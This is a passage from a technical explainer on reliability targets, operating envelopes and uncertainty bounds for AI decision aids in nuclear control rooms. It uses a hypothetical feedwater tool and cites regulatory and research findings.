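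The crew would probably catch more of these errors, since nothing else is going wrong and it can take its time. False proposals still need their own limit, expressed as a number per year. A developer who reports only the tool's performance on recorded faults omits what may be the larger part of the risk.

### How much reliability anyone can claim for software

Some values in the table require more reliability than regulators would let a plant claim even for ordinary software. ONR's Safety Assessment Principles treat one failure in 100,000 demands as about the best that current data and methods can support for common-cause failure in a simple system. For complex or novel systems, they allow for a worse figure, such as one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. A group of nuclear regulators that includes ONR has advised extreme caution about any claim better than one in 10,000 for a single software-based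 system.

A trained AI model is complex and novel, so the reliability in the last row of the table, one failure in 100,000 demands, is out of reach, and the level in the row above is nearly so. Adelard goes further and concludes that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications.

These limits don't rule out the original target of one in 100, which is much less demanding. A plant would still need enough relevant tests to support it.

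### What regulators ask for

No regulator in the UK, the US or Canada is known to have published a required failure probability for AI, but existing duties still apply. UK law requires plants to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking further precautions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. US plants may make many changes without NRC approval, but not changes that would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident covered by the plant's safety analysis. An AI tool that caused extra trips could therefore need approval even if it wasn't classed as safety equipment.

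The NRC began reviewing whether its rules were adequate for AI in June 2023 and published the results in October 2024. It examined its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found them generally sufficient, although some areas might need clarification. The agency's website gives no reliability figure for AI.

Despite the overall finding of "generally sufficient", some gaps are large. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Southwest Research Institute, which did the analysis for the NRC, identified 71 guides with potential gaps. It judged the guidance on safety software adequate, with possible additions, but found that the guidance on special computations generally did too little to help reviewers evaluate AI methods. The regulations mostly leave open how a plant does its calculations, but they call for physics-based models of emergency core cooling, so a plant could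 not simply substitute a trained model there.

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the UK and the US sort uses of AI into four regions by how serious a failure would be and how autonomous the AI is. When a failure would be serious but the AI has little autonomy, people can check its output before acting on it. When a failure would be serious and the AI is highly autonomous, people may be unable to check the output in a reasonable time, so either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to deal with its failure.

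The feedwater tool belongs with the more autonomous systems when the crew lacks time to check its proposals. Its autonomy is nominally low because an operator must carry out each proposal, but the operator's approval adds little if a proper check takes 20 minutes and the crew has 10. Decisions that seem to have low consequences can also affect safety. CNSC, ONR and NRC describe an AI that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which trips the reactor and makes the safety systems respond more often than they should.

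For an AI decision aid in a control room, the three regulators think it reasonable to expect a plant to start with the existing standards for control rooms, software and classification. The plant would then use a gap analysis to find where those standards don't fit AI, and add other protection to cover the gaps. The regulators also prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, and warn that some uses would be very hard to justify because the consequences of failure are so severe.

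This advice is sensible but has no legal force. The regulators state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that one country's acceptance of an AI system does not oblige another country to accept it. They also don't say how to quantify the risk. A plant can use the four regions to judge how much scrutiny to expect, but it can't derive a value of p from them.

The IAEA report of September 2025 has even less formal weight, because it is a technical report and not one of the agency's safety standards. Its recommendations are expert opinions and do not rest on a consensus of member states. The report covers the graded approach, long established in nuclear regulation, in which controls become stricter as the likelihood and consequences of failure increase. Under this approach, a tool that searches old pump reports needs much less evidence than one that proposes reducing power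 during a fault. The calculation with f, p, q and r is one way to quantify that difference.

### What ONR's consultants propose

ONR commissioned two reports from Adelard to work out how it could regulate AI in practice. One describes AI systems and how to assess their risk, and the other sets out a programme of research and regulation. As research, they impose no duties on plants, but they are the most detailed account so far of what a British safety justification for AI might contain.

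A justification for a computer-based system in a UK nuclear plant has two parts. The developer shows that it followed good practice at every stage, and independent assessors then examine the finished system. Adelard finds that AI makes both parts harder. Developers have little settled good practice to follow. Good practice is also usually meant to find and remove faults at each stage. Engineers can fix ordinary code by correcting the faulty lines, but retraining a model to remove one error can change its behaviour elsewhere and introduce new errors. The independent assessors rely heavily on tests, which cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs.

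Adelard therefore puts most of the burden on the system around the AI, including the sensors, the operators, the procedures and the training data. It offers three arguments that a plant might use, separately or together:

- Nothing the AI could produce would cause a hazard.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but other equipment or people would prevent it.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but it prevents or reduces greater ones.

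The first argument suits an optimiser that adjusts a setting within a range that engineers have shown to be safe throughout. Adelard points out that a random number generator confined to the same range would be just as safe, so the plant still has to show that the AI is worth having. The second argument fits the feedwater tool best, and its strength depends on q and r. The third involves comparing the plant's risk with and without the AI.

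To find the hazards, Adelard would have engineers define the system's boundaries, then model it from several viewpoints, such as data flow and the crew's tasks. They would apply prompts such as "more", "less" and "other" to each model. For the feedwater tool, "more" points to an excessive power cut, and "other" might point to a proposal based on the wrong pump's readings. Finally, they would decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and what should trigger a new analysis.

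In its summary of the two reports, Adelard lists how easily people can detect a failure, how serious it would be and whether they can recover from it as factors in deployment decisions. The simple formula combines detection and recovery in q, but it is better to estimate them separately. A crew might notice nine out of ten bad proposals but have time to recover from only half of those, in which case q is 0.55, not the 0.1 you would get by counting detection alone.

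The consultants also conclude that a model's own confidence score is not a probability and should not go into a reliability calculation. A display that reads "99% confident" is therefore no evidence that p is 0.01. They also conclude that, without significant progress in assurance, fully autonomous AI is likely to be limited to uses where all its possible behaviour is demonstrably safe. Adelard would start any assurance scheme with AI that informs, advises or controls something narrow, such as a single valve.

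### Whether to insist on a number

A fixed target makes a reliability claim testable. If a plant writes down "no more than one failure in 100 demands" before it sees the results, the supplier can't later describe three failures in 100 as good performance. Calculating the target also shows which assumption affects it most. In the feedwater case, a shared sensor fault makes the AI's target a hundred times stricter, and an engineer who called the protection system "robust" without doing the calculation might never have noticed.

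*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), published by the AI Now Institute, recounts an earlier dispute over numerical estimates in nuclear safety. A 1975 US study introduced such estimates for reactor accidents. Critics objected to its uncertain data and the causes it left out, and by 1979 the NRC had moved away from it. The Three Mile Island accident followed, and it was of a type that the study had rated among the most probable. The estimates had been useful despite their flaws, but they had given too little weight to what operators might do. The equivalent mistake with an AI tool would be to measure p carefully but guess q.

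The most serious objection to a numerical target is that p depends on the condition of the plant as well as on the model. A pump fails partly by chance, but a trained model that does not keep learning normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so it fails either every time or never on a given input. Its failure probability is therefore the chance that a demand brings an input on which it fails. Suppose the feedwater tool fails only when two pumps weaken together. If that happens in 1% of demands, p is 0.01. If the pumps age and it happens in 10%, p rises to 0.1, although the software has not changed. A figure for p means little without a description of the plant states it applies to.

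Guerra and Khlaaf are sceptical of AI reliability for other reasons. They write mainly about generative AI that drafts licensing documents, and some of their evidence does not apply to the control room. They say nuclear systems need "95–99 percent" reliability, and contrast this with language models that answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly. Those tests date from 2024 and measured recall of facts, which has little to do with forecasting a water level. The range is also lenient. A system that is 95% reliable fails on one demand in 20, five times as often as the feedwater tool is allowed to, and a protection system has to do far better than 99%.

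Three of Guerra and Khlaaf's points do apply to operation. First, people tend to trust a machine's output over other information, so q may be much higher than a plant assumes. Second, small changes in wording cut the accuracy of language models on medical questions by up to 38%, which suggests that a model that tests well may do worse when its input changes slightly. Third, they argue that weaknesses in commercial language models could compromise the operation of existing plants. They cite attacks on models but none on a working reactor. Unlike an ordinary fault, however, an attack can be timed for a real emergency, in which case the AI's average failure rate is irrelevant and the calculation no longer holds.

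A strict ceiling can also exclude a tool that would make the plant safer. Suppose the crew, working without the AI, would choose a bad power reduction on one demand in 20. The accident frequency would be 0.05 × 0.0001, or 5 in a million a year. With an AI that fails on one demand in ten, and a crew that catches nine in ten of those failures and otherwise follows the advice, the frequency would be 1 in a million a year, which is ten times the ceiling but a fifth of the risk without the tool. UK law leaves room for this argument because it emphasises what is reasonably practicable. The plant would need good evidence of how the crew performs alone, and would have to show that no simpler aid could do as well.

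On balance, plants should set a figure for how reliable the AI must be. The figure is most useful if they set it before buying the AI, as a requirement that the evidence may fail to meet. If the evidence can't support any value below 1, the engineers can put p = 1 into the formula and treat the AI as wrong every time. In the feedwater case, the accident frequency is then 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 100 times the ceiling. An independent check that let through only one bad proposal in 100 would bring the frequency down to the ceiling, but the plant would then have to prove the check's reliability instead of the AI's.

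## Checking that the data cover the plant states that matter

A failure rate of one in 100 applies only to the kinds of fault engineers tested the AI on. The AI's operating envelope is the range of plant states and inputs in which tests have shown that it works. A trained model has no built-in check that stops it outside this range. It produces a forecast even when the readings are unlike any in its training data, and that forecast looks the same on the screen as a reliable one.

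### Why AI for abnormal events learns mostly from simulators

A sensor that records once a second produces about 31.5 million readings a year, and a ten-minute feedwater fault accounts for 600 of them. If that were the year's only fault, software that labelled every reading "normal" would be right 99.998% of the time but would miss the fault.

*Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a review for Sweden's radiation safety regulator, reports that plant sensors across the industry supply plenty of data, but most of it comes from normal running. Near misses and minor incidents are very rare, even when analysts pool national and international records. In one earlier survey that the review draws on, 67% of the applications used simulated data. The share among applications more widely is uncertain, because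 about two thirds of those collected for the review had no clear description of their data.

Sharing records between plants helps, and the IAEA report describes it as essential for some uses because no single plant is likely to have enough relevant data. But another plant's pumps, valves and gauges may behave differently. *CTF4Nuclear* (2026), a public benchmark for nuclear AI models, keeps its datasets small to reflect how scarce and expensive data often are in the field.

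Developers can't safely fill the gap by depriving a working steam generator of water, so they use simulators, which calculate flows, pressures and temperatures from physical laws and can run thousands of accidents without danger. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) explains that detailed simulations are far too slow for real-time decision support, so researchers train faster AI models, called surrogates, to imitate them. A surrogate can reproduce the simulator's errors and introduce new ones.

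Real records can also mislead a model. Crews nearly always respond to a low-level alarm, so in the records the level nearly always recovers after the alarm. A model trained on these records may learn that the level recovers by itself, and then show a crew a forecast of recovery while they are still deciding whether to act.

### What changes between the simulator and the plant

A simulator outputs the exact water level, so unless developers deliberately add faults, the AI trains on readings with no delay, drift or sticking. A simulated pump delivers the flow listed in the manufacturer's data, while a pump that has run for 20 years may deliver less at the same speed. Simulated crews follow a script, so they don't stop the emergency injection by mistake, as the crew at Three Mile Island did. Most simulated accidents start with one fault in a plant that is otherwise working properly.

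Engineers who monitor bridges and buildings have the same problem. According to *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (2025), models trained only on simulations tend to fit the idealised physics too closely and fail in the field, where measurements are noisy and the surroundings are more complicated.

*FactoryNet* (2026) measured the gap between simulation and reality on industrial robots. Detectors trained on an uncalibrated simulation could not detect faults on the real machines in any configuration tested. The researchers then adjusted the simulator to match one fault on one robot, a change in the load it carried. A detector trained only on the adjusted simulation recognised that fault in the real motor current with a score of 0.91 to 0.98, up from 0.61. (The score is the chance that the detector ranks a faulty sample above a healthy one, so 0.5 is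 equivalent to guessing.) When the detector instead used data on how closely the joints followed their commands, the score improved only after the simulator also copied the timing of the real data recorder. Most people simulating a pump fault would not think to copy that timing.

*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a literature review, describes more encouraging studies of pumps, bearings and fuel cells, in which simulated data improved fault diagnosis. The developers trained their models to ignore features that distinguish simulated data from real data. This training needs real data from the target machine, and a nuclear plant has plenty from normal running but very little from faults. In the robot tests, a similar adjustment made no difference.

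Robots are an imperfect guide to reactors, because engineers have compared nuclear simulation codes with experiments for decades. Even so, Håkansson and Blackett report that the main technical obstacle to using machine learning in equipment reliability analysis is the mismatch between its mostly simulated training data and conditions in full-scale plants. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* that models of the reactor core need to get better at handling cases outside their training data.

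More tests in the same simulator can't reveal plant conditions that the simulator leaves out. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes software that trains a model on a nuclear plant simulator, tests it in the same simulator, and later adds real operating data. The early tests are a sensible way to find bad models cheaply. But if the simulated pump never wears out, the model can pass without being trained or tested on a worn one.

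The IAEA report accepts simulated data for training but recommends plant data for testing, with laboratory data as the next best choice. Developers who test on simulated data must justify their relevance and show that the model isn't responding to quirks of the simulation. If a test mixes real and simulated data, the report recommends a separate result for the real data. That result may rest on only a handful of events, but averaging them with thousands of simulated ones would hide it.

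### Defining the operating envelope

Engineers can define the envelope in five steps:

1. List the inputs that the AI reads and the plant conditions that could change the right answer. The feedwater tool reads flows, level, pressure and power. The right power cut also depends on things it does not read directly, such as pump wear, the state of the gauges and what the crew has already done.
2. Map the data over those conditions, counting events and not readings. The 600 seconds of data from one pump fault are one event. Real and simulated events need separate counts.
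3. Look for gaps, especially in combinations. Ten conditions with five possible values each give nearly 10 million combinations, and at one minute per simulation a single computer would need more than 18 years to run them. Engineers have to choose which ones to run, using the plant's failure history and their knowledge of which faults make each other worse.
4. Keep whole scenarios out of training and use them for the test. If developers shuffle individual seconds of data between the two, the test will contain near-copies of what the model has already learned.
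5. Decide what the AI must refuse to answer. The IAEA report advises against assuming anything about performance outside the tested range. Where tests show that a system is unreliable, the plant can block its output or have it tell the operators to take over.

*Learned Graph Bases for Neural Operators on Power-System Transients* (2026), a study of electricity grids, shows how to do the fourth step. One of its tests uses faults on four transmission lines that had no faults in the training data. Another splits the cases at random, so the test includes lines that did have faults in the training data, and failures caused by unfamiliar conditions should disappear. Comparing the two results shows how far a good score depends on familiar cases. For the feedwater tool, the equivalent would be to leave every fault of one pump, or every fault that develops at a certain speed, out of the training data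 and test the tool on those faults.

The map for the invented feedwater tool might look like this:

| Condition | Simulated events | Real events | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pump stops suddenly at full power | 2,000 | 3 | Answer |
| One pump stops suddenly at half power | 40 | 0 | Refuse until engineers have run more cases |
| One pump loses flow slowly | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| A level gauge drifts during a pump fault | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
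| Two pumps fail together | 0 | 0 | Refuse |

Three real events are far too few to establish a failure rate, but they could expose a serious error in the simulator. The bigger difficulty is that four of the five decisions are refusals, and the software can refuse only if it identifies the current condition.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs while the AI is running

The simplest check is whether each reading lies within the range in the training data. This misses odd combinations of ordinary readings, so engineers also measure how far the whole set of readings is from the training data. A common measure is:

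**T² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)**

Here x is the set of current readings, μ is the set of their averages in the training data, and S measures how much each reading varies and how closely the readings vary together. Suppose feedwater flow and steam flow normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.95. If both are one standard deviation above average, T² is about 1. If one is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, T² is 40, although neither reading is unusual by itself.

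T² can fail when the training data form separate groups. If the data come only from full power and half power, their average is about 75% power. T² would then be very low at 75% power, indicating that this state is highly familiar even though the training data contain no examples of it.

To calculate reconstruction error, a model compresses the readings into a few numbers, rebuilds the readings from them, and adds up the squared differences between the original and rebuilt values. A model trained on healthy data should rebuild healthy readings well and strange ones badly. But a very flexible model may also rebuild strange readings well, and several gauges that go wrong together can still look consistent.

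Developers can also train several models and compare their answers. If five models forecast levels between 26% and 28%, the input is probably familiar, whereas forecasts between 18% and 35% are a warning that it may not be. However, models trained on the same data can all agree on the same wrong answer.

*OperAItor* (2026) compared distance and reconstruction error on a chemical process. The software reduced the readings to their main patterns of variation, measured distance within those patterns as T², and treated the remainder as reconstruction error. Fifteen minutes into one run, the researchers introduced a false offset in a pressure sensor. The reconstruction error rose first, because the reading no longer matched the others, and the software confirmed the fault within a minute. The larger rise in T² came at about minute 47, once the false reading had affected the process itself. That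 was half an hour after the fault, too late for a crew with 10 minutes to act.

Detecting a fault was easier than identifying it. The diagnostic software often confused faults that had similar early symptoms, such as a restricted vent and a false pressure reading. This confusion matters less for deciding whether to withhold a forecast, because the AI can do that without knowing the cause.

### Tests with false and faulty readings

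Tests on real reactor data are rare. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data*, used data from Purdue University's research reactor to test whether software could recognise false readings. They trained a model to forecast the neutron count, which indicates the reactor's power, five seconds ahead. The training data covered only normal operation, including start-ups and shutdowns. The software raised an alarm when the average difference between the forecast and measured values over 5 or 60 seconds was too large.

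To test for false alarms, the researchers used nine real power changes and 11 real emergency shutdowns. They then simulated an attacker who replays the readings from an old shutdown while the reactor is still at high power. The software raised false alarms in about 0.8% of seconds during normal running, 0.8% around the emergency shutdowns and 0.07% during the power changes. It missed about 19% of the falsified seconds, mostly just after the false data began. It caught the attack every time once the falsified power began to fall.

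In a plant that runs all year, a false alarm rate of 0.8% would make the AI's output unavailable for about 71 hours. A commercial plant runs more steadily than a research reactor, so its rate could be lower. Purdue's reactor has a maximum power of 10 kilowatts, about one 300,000th that of a large power reactor, and has no steam generators. The result supports the method, but the figures can't be applied directly to a power plant.

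Dahm and colleagues also show that the results depend heavily on where the developer sets the alarm threshold. In a simpler version of the software that judged each second separately, the strictest threshold raised false alarms in 12% of normal seconds. The loosest threshold reduced false alarms to 0.1%, but accuracy on the falsified data was only about 66%. Each attack consisted of 120 seconds of genuine readings followed by 70 seconds of false ones, so software that never raised an alarm would have scored about 63%.

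The researchers also wrote rules by hand to help identify what was false. One rule compared the neutron count with its reported rate of change. It flagged all the suspicious seconds when only the count was false, but none when the attacker had falsified both. A shared gauge fault can escape detection in the same way, because the two wrong readings agree. The researchers did not test slow sensor drift, which they leave to future work.

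Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested forecasting models against drift and seven other sensor faults in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*. Their data came from air quality monitoring, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and road traffic, not from nuclear plants. They altered the readings that each model received, for example by making sensors drift, stick or go silent, and compared its forecasts with what really happened. Some of the models that were most accurate on clean data became much less accurate with faulty sensors, and the ranking of models could change. A plant that chooses a model by its accuracy on clean data may therefore choose the wrong one.

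Chronos-2, a large general-purpose forecasting model, did not solve the problem. On two of the datasets, its errors increased more in the worst fault than any other model's. On the other two, even with clean data, it did no better than simply predicting that the last value would stay the same.

Training on similar faults made some models more robust, but Windmann and colleagues warn that a good result applies only to the faults they tested. They introduced one type of fault at a time and left out cases in which a bad forecast changes the process that the sensors are measuring. A control-room crew that acts on a bad forecast changes the plant, and therefore the next readings. The researchers advise prospective users to test a model against faults recorded on their own system.

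### A slow loss of flow with a drifting gauge

Suppose the developers of the hypothetical feedwater tool trained it only on sudden pump trips. After such a trip, total flow drops within seconds, then levels off at 60 to 90% of normal as the remaining pumps speed up. Now a pump loses flow gradually, and when the alarm sounds, total flow is at 85% of normal and still falling. One of the three level gauges has also drifted and reads 6 percentage points too high. The tool averages the three readings, so its starting level is 2 points too high.

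The tool forecasts that its proposed power cut will keep the level above 27%. The drifting gauge makes that forecast 2 points too high, and the continuing loss of flow, which the tool has never encountered, adds another 6 points of error. The real level falls to 19%, and the reactor trips. Either error alone would have left the level above the trip point, at 25% or 21%, so separate tests of slow faults and drifting gauges could both have ended without a trip.

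A distance check on the current readings would probably miss the slow loss, because 85% flow and a falling level also occur after a sudden trip. A check that included the previous half hour would be more likely to catch it, since none of the training cases contains a long decline. Comparing several models would not help if they had all been trained only on sudden trips, because they would all predict that the flow would level off.

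Reconstruction error should expose the drifting gauge, because the three gauges agree in the training data. If the drift built up over weeks, the plant could repair the gauge before the pump failed. But if the developers had added a lot of random error to the simulated readings, the software might accept a 6-point difference as normal. A simpler precaution is to use the middle reading of the three instead of the average, which removes the error from a single bad gauge without any AI.

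Until the developers have added slow faults to the training and test data, engineers can set fixed rules for when the tool should give no answer, such as when the flow has been falling for more than two minutes or the gauges differ by more than 3 points. Engineers can check such rules directly, and the crew can understand why the tool gave no answer.

Refusing to answer still adds risk, because a missing output counts as a failure on demand. Suppose that 30% of the plant's feedwater faults develop slowly. If the tool gave a wrong answer for every slow fault and the crew missed one in ten of those errors, these faults alone would cause accidents at 30 times the ceiling of one in 10 million a year. If it refused every time and the crew mishandled 2% of the refusals, the frequency would be six times the ceiling. To get below the ceiling, the plant would have to extend the envelope to cover slow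 faults, or remove them from the tool's job and train the crew to handle them without it.

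## Putting error bounds on a prediction

Even inside its operating envelope, an AI tool makes bigger errors on some forecasts than on others. In the feedwater case, the crew needs to know how often the tool is wrong by more than the 7-point margin above the trip. An error bound puts a range around the forecast of 27%, for example a 95% interval from 21% to 33%. Such intervals are well calibrated if 95% of them contain the true level.

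### Why average accuracy says little about one decision

Suppose two tools each make 100 forecasts. One is wrong by 1.36 points every time. The other is wrong by 1 point on 96 forecasts and by 10 points on the remaining four. Their average errors are the same, but with a margin of 7 points, only the second tool makes errors large enough to trip the reactor.

*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* describes an AI model that imitates a severe-accident simulator for a Korean pressurised water reactor and forecasts 72 hours in five-minute steps. The researchers tested it on 1,100 simulated accidents not used in training. The median score was 0.947, on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average value. But about 3.8% of the accidents, or roughly 42, scored below zero. The researchers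 could screen out these failures by measuring how far each forecast strayed from the training data, but the screen accepted only about 37% of the accidents and sent the rest to the slower simulator.

### Noise and missing knowledge

Some forecasting error comes from noise. Gauge readings fluctuate, boiling water behaves irregularly, and two identical pump faults never develop in quite the same way. Specialists call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more data will not remove it. The rest, epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the model has not learned, perhaps because its training data included few similar faults, and can be reduced with more relevant data.

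Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, list noisy data, gaps in the data, use outside the training range, an unsuitable model and the randomness of training itself as sources of error. They warn that engineers can usually measure only the combined effect. When a method does separate noise from missing knowledge, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

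**σ² = σ²(noise) + σ²(missing knowledge)**

If noise alone gives the feedwater forecast a standard deviation of 3 points and missing knowledge contributes 2.6, the total is about 4. A developer who counts only the noise will report intervals that are too narrow. Separating the two sources also helps the developer decide what to fix, because a better gauge reduces noise but doesn't make up for having few examples of a slow loss of flow in the training data.

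### Models that estimate their own uncertainty

A Gaussian process is a model that assumes similar inputs give similar outputs. A function called the kernel, written k, sets how quickly that similarity fades with distance. For a new input x₀, the forecast m and its variance v are:

**m = k₀ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y**

**v = k(x₀, x₀) + s² − k₀ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k₀**

Here y is the set of training outputs with their average subtracted. K records how similar the training inputs are to each other, and k₀ records how similar each one is to the new input. The noise variance is s², and I is the identity matrix. The last term in v is how much the training data reduce the uncertainty. Far from the data, this term shrinks to zero and the interval widens, as an engineer would want.

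The exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training cases, so doubling the data makes it eight times slower. The choice of kernel can also greatly change the intervals. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, none of them nuclear. For a ship's gas turbine running faster than in the training data, one kernel gave intervals that contained every true value but were twice as wide as the whole range of possible answers. For building designs outside the training range, changing the kernel raised the share of true values inside the 95% intervals from 8% to 48%.

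Bayesian neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles all produce several forecasts of the same quantity and compare them. If network i gives a forecast mᵢ and a noise variance vᵢ, then:

**total variance = average of the vᵢ + variance of the mᵢ**

The disagreement between the forecasts stands for missing knowledge. The methods differ in where the networks come from.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each internal weight where an ordinary network has a fixed number. Training updates these distributions by Bayes' rule:

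**P(weights | data) ∝ P(data | weights) × P(weights)**

The software then draws many sets of weights and makes a forecast with each. Nobody can do the exact calculation for a network of useful size, so developers approximate it. The result also depends partly on the distribution they started from.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, which the software runs many times on the same input, randomly switching off some of its neurons each time. The spread of the results serves as the error estimate. The method is easy to add, but the spread depends on the share of neurons the developer chooses to switch off, and it is often too small in unfamiliar conditions. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, trained from different random starting points. Five networks need five times the training and memory of one, and they can still make the same mistake.

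Computing error bounds is rarely too slow for a ten-minute decision. In a heat-conduction test, *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) measured running times of 2.1 milliseconds for one network, 10.5 for an ensemble of five and 107 for a method that needs 50 dropout runs. The ensemble's intervals were a bigger problem because they contained only 52% of the true values. They extended two standard deviations each way, which should cover about 95% of normally distributed errors.

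### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds an interval from a model's past errors, so it works with any model. Engineers set aside n events that played no part in training and record the absolute error of the forecast for each one. They then rank these errors from smallest to largest. For an interval that should contain the true value with probability 1 − α, they take the error at position

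**r = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up**

and call it q. The interval for a new forecast ŷ runs from ŷ − q to ŷ + q, and the method guarantees that

**P(ŷ − q ≤ true value ≤ ŷ + q) ≥ 1 − α**

The guarantee holds because, if the new event is of the same kind as the other n, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The errors don't have to follow a normal distribution or any other particular one. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction* (2026) applied the method to the swelling of reactor metals under radiation, because a model's own 90% interval has no such guarantee.

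By the same formula, the guarantee needs at least 19 events for a 95% interval and at least 99 for a 99% interval. The feedwater tool has three real events for a sudden pump stop at full power, so even an interval based on the largest of the three errors has guaranteed coverage of only 75%. Simulated events can make up the shortfall, but the guarantee then applies only to simulated events.

The guarantee holds on average over all new events, and the basic method gives easy and hard cases intervals of the same width. One remedy is to divide each error by an estimate u of how hard the case is, find q from these scaled errors, and use ŷ ± qu as the interval. Another is to calculate a separate q for each plant state, which requires enough events in every state. In *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining*, Nichols, Mascolino and Osborne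 (2026) produced u by combining two extra networks, one to estimate the model's error and one to estimate noise in the training simulations. They report much narrower intervals with the same coverage, and smaller misses when the true value fell outside the interval. They point out that no finite set of calibration events can guarantee coverage for every individual case.

Coverage also depends on which calibration events happen to be chosen. In *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) repeated the calibration 10,000 times with 100 randomly chosen measurements each time, and the coverage varied as theory predicts. According to that theory, a nominal 95% interval actually covers between 91% and 98% of new measurements for nine out of ten such calibration sets. Nuclear safety analysts often account for this variation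 by requiring 95% coverage with 95% confidence, known as the 95/95 criterion.

### When the conformal guarantee fails

The guarantee requires the calibration events and the new event to be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. If the plant has changed since the calibration, they are no longer exchangeable.

Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods of putting error bounds on predictions. When the test data resembled the training data, every conformal method's 95% intervals contained at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. The team then tested conditions that were rare in the training data or missing from it, such as hotter weather at a gas-fired power plant or a new fault in a jet engine. Average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval. The predictions within deep ensembles varied more where the errors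 were larger, but not nearly enough, and their intervals contained only 60% of the true values.

Lawal and colleagues found that the twelfth method avoided unreliable intervals mostly by giving no usable interval at all. It gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one, and can't produce a usable interval when too few do. That happened for 85% of the points in the changed conditions. For the remaining points, coverage was usually close to 95%, but it was 67% on a concrete-strength dataset.

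One of the datasets came from air-quality sensors in an Italian city. The models were trained on readings from before December, and their intervals covered 93 to 97% of the hours held back from that period. From December to March, the Gaussian process's intervals covered 69 to 74% of the hours in each month. Hardly any winter readings fell outside the earlier range, because the change was in how the sensors' response related to the air. A feedwater tool's intervals could likewise become too narrow as a gauge slowly ages, even if every reading stays within the range the tool was trained on.

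Correlated readings can break the guarantee even when nothing has changed. Lawal and colleagues showed this with jet engines that each supplied a long series of measurements. The basic conformal method covered 96% of measurements from new engines when they calibrated it on engines kept entirely out of training. Coverage fell to 90%, and to 78% in the worst-covered stage of engine life, when they instead picked calibration measurements at random, so that each engine supplied both training and calibration data. The model's errors were smaller on engines it had trained on, so the calibration errors understated its errors on new engines.

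For the feedwater tool, this means calibrating on whole pump faults, with each fault counted as one test. The 600 seconds of a ten-minute fault are not independent tests, so putting 600 into the formula for r would greatly overstate the support for the interval.

### How the methods compare on nuclear data

Wu and colleagues began with artificial data, for which they knew the correct 95% interval. They drew 1,000 points around a wavy curve. The standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.1 at one end to 1.0 in the middle and fell back to 0.1 at the other, so a good method had to give narrow intervals at the ends and wide ones in the middle.

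The deep ensemble came close to the correct interval. Conformal prediction with scaled errors also came close when a model made of decision trees estimated the scale, but its intervals adapted less well when a neural network did. The Bayesian neural network's intervals adapted slightly. Monte Carlo dropout, the Gaussian process and basic conformal prediction gave intervals of nearly constant width, too wide at the ends and too narrow in the middle. The researchers had set up the Gaussian process to assume equal noise everywhere, so its intervals were unlikely to adapt.

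The second test used measurements from SAFARI-1, a research reactor in South Africa. Operators had placed copper wires along the fuel, and the wires' radioactivity showed how many neutrons had reached each height. The models predicted this profile from height and control rod position. The measurements had a statistical error of about 7%, and the recorded rod positions covered only about 100 of a possible 600 millimetres.

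At two fuel positions, one near the centre of the core and one at its edge, the Bayesian network, dropout and the ensemble all predicted the profile closely. The ensemble had the narrowest 95% intervals, dropout had the widest, and the Bayesian network's were in between. Wu and colleagues suggest that the ensemble may underestimate the uncertainty where the data vary most, while dropout may overestimate it where they are stable. The study gives no coverage percentages for either test, so readers cannot tell which intervals were right. Still, the results show that the stated uncertainty can depend on the method even when the predictions agree.

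Wu and colleagues knew of no earlier use of conformal prediction in nuclear engineering. Cazzola and colleagues have since applied it to predictions of the critical heat flux, the rate of heating at which water stops cooling a hot surface properly. They used 22,872 laboratory measurements and aimed for 95% coverage. Intervals of constant width covered 93.1% of the test measurements. Intervals that adapted to each case covered 96.9% and were narrower on average, at 23% of the predicted value compared with 31%. The adaptive intervals were widest where an engineer would expect prediction to be hardest, in the transition between two physical ways that cooling breaks down, and were sometimes wider there than the predicted value.

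These results are encouraging, but Cazzola and colleagues used measurements from every laboratory experiment in both training and testing. The jet-engine result suggests that coverage would be lower for a new experiment.

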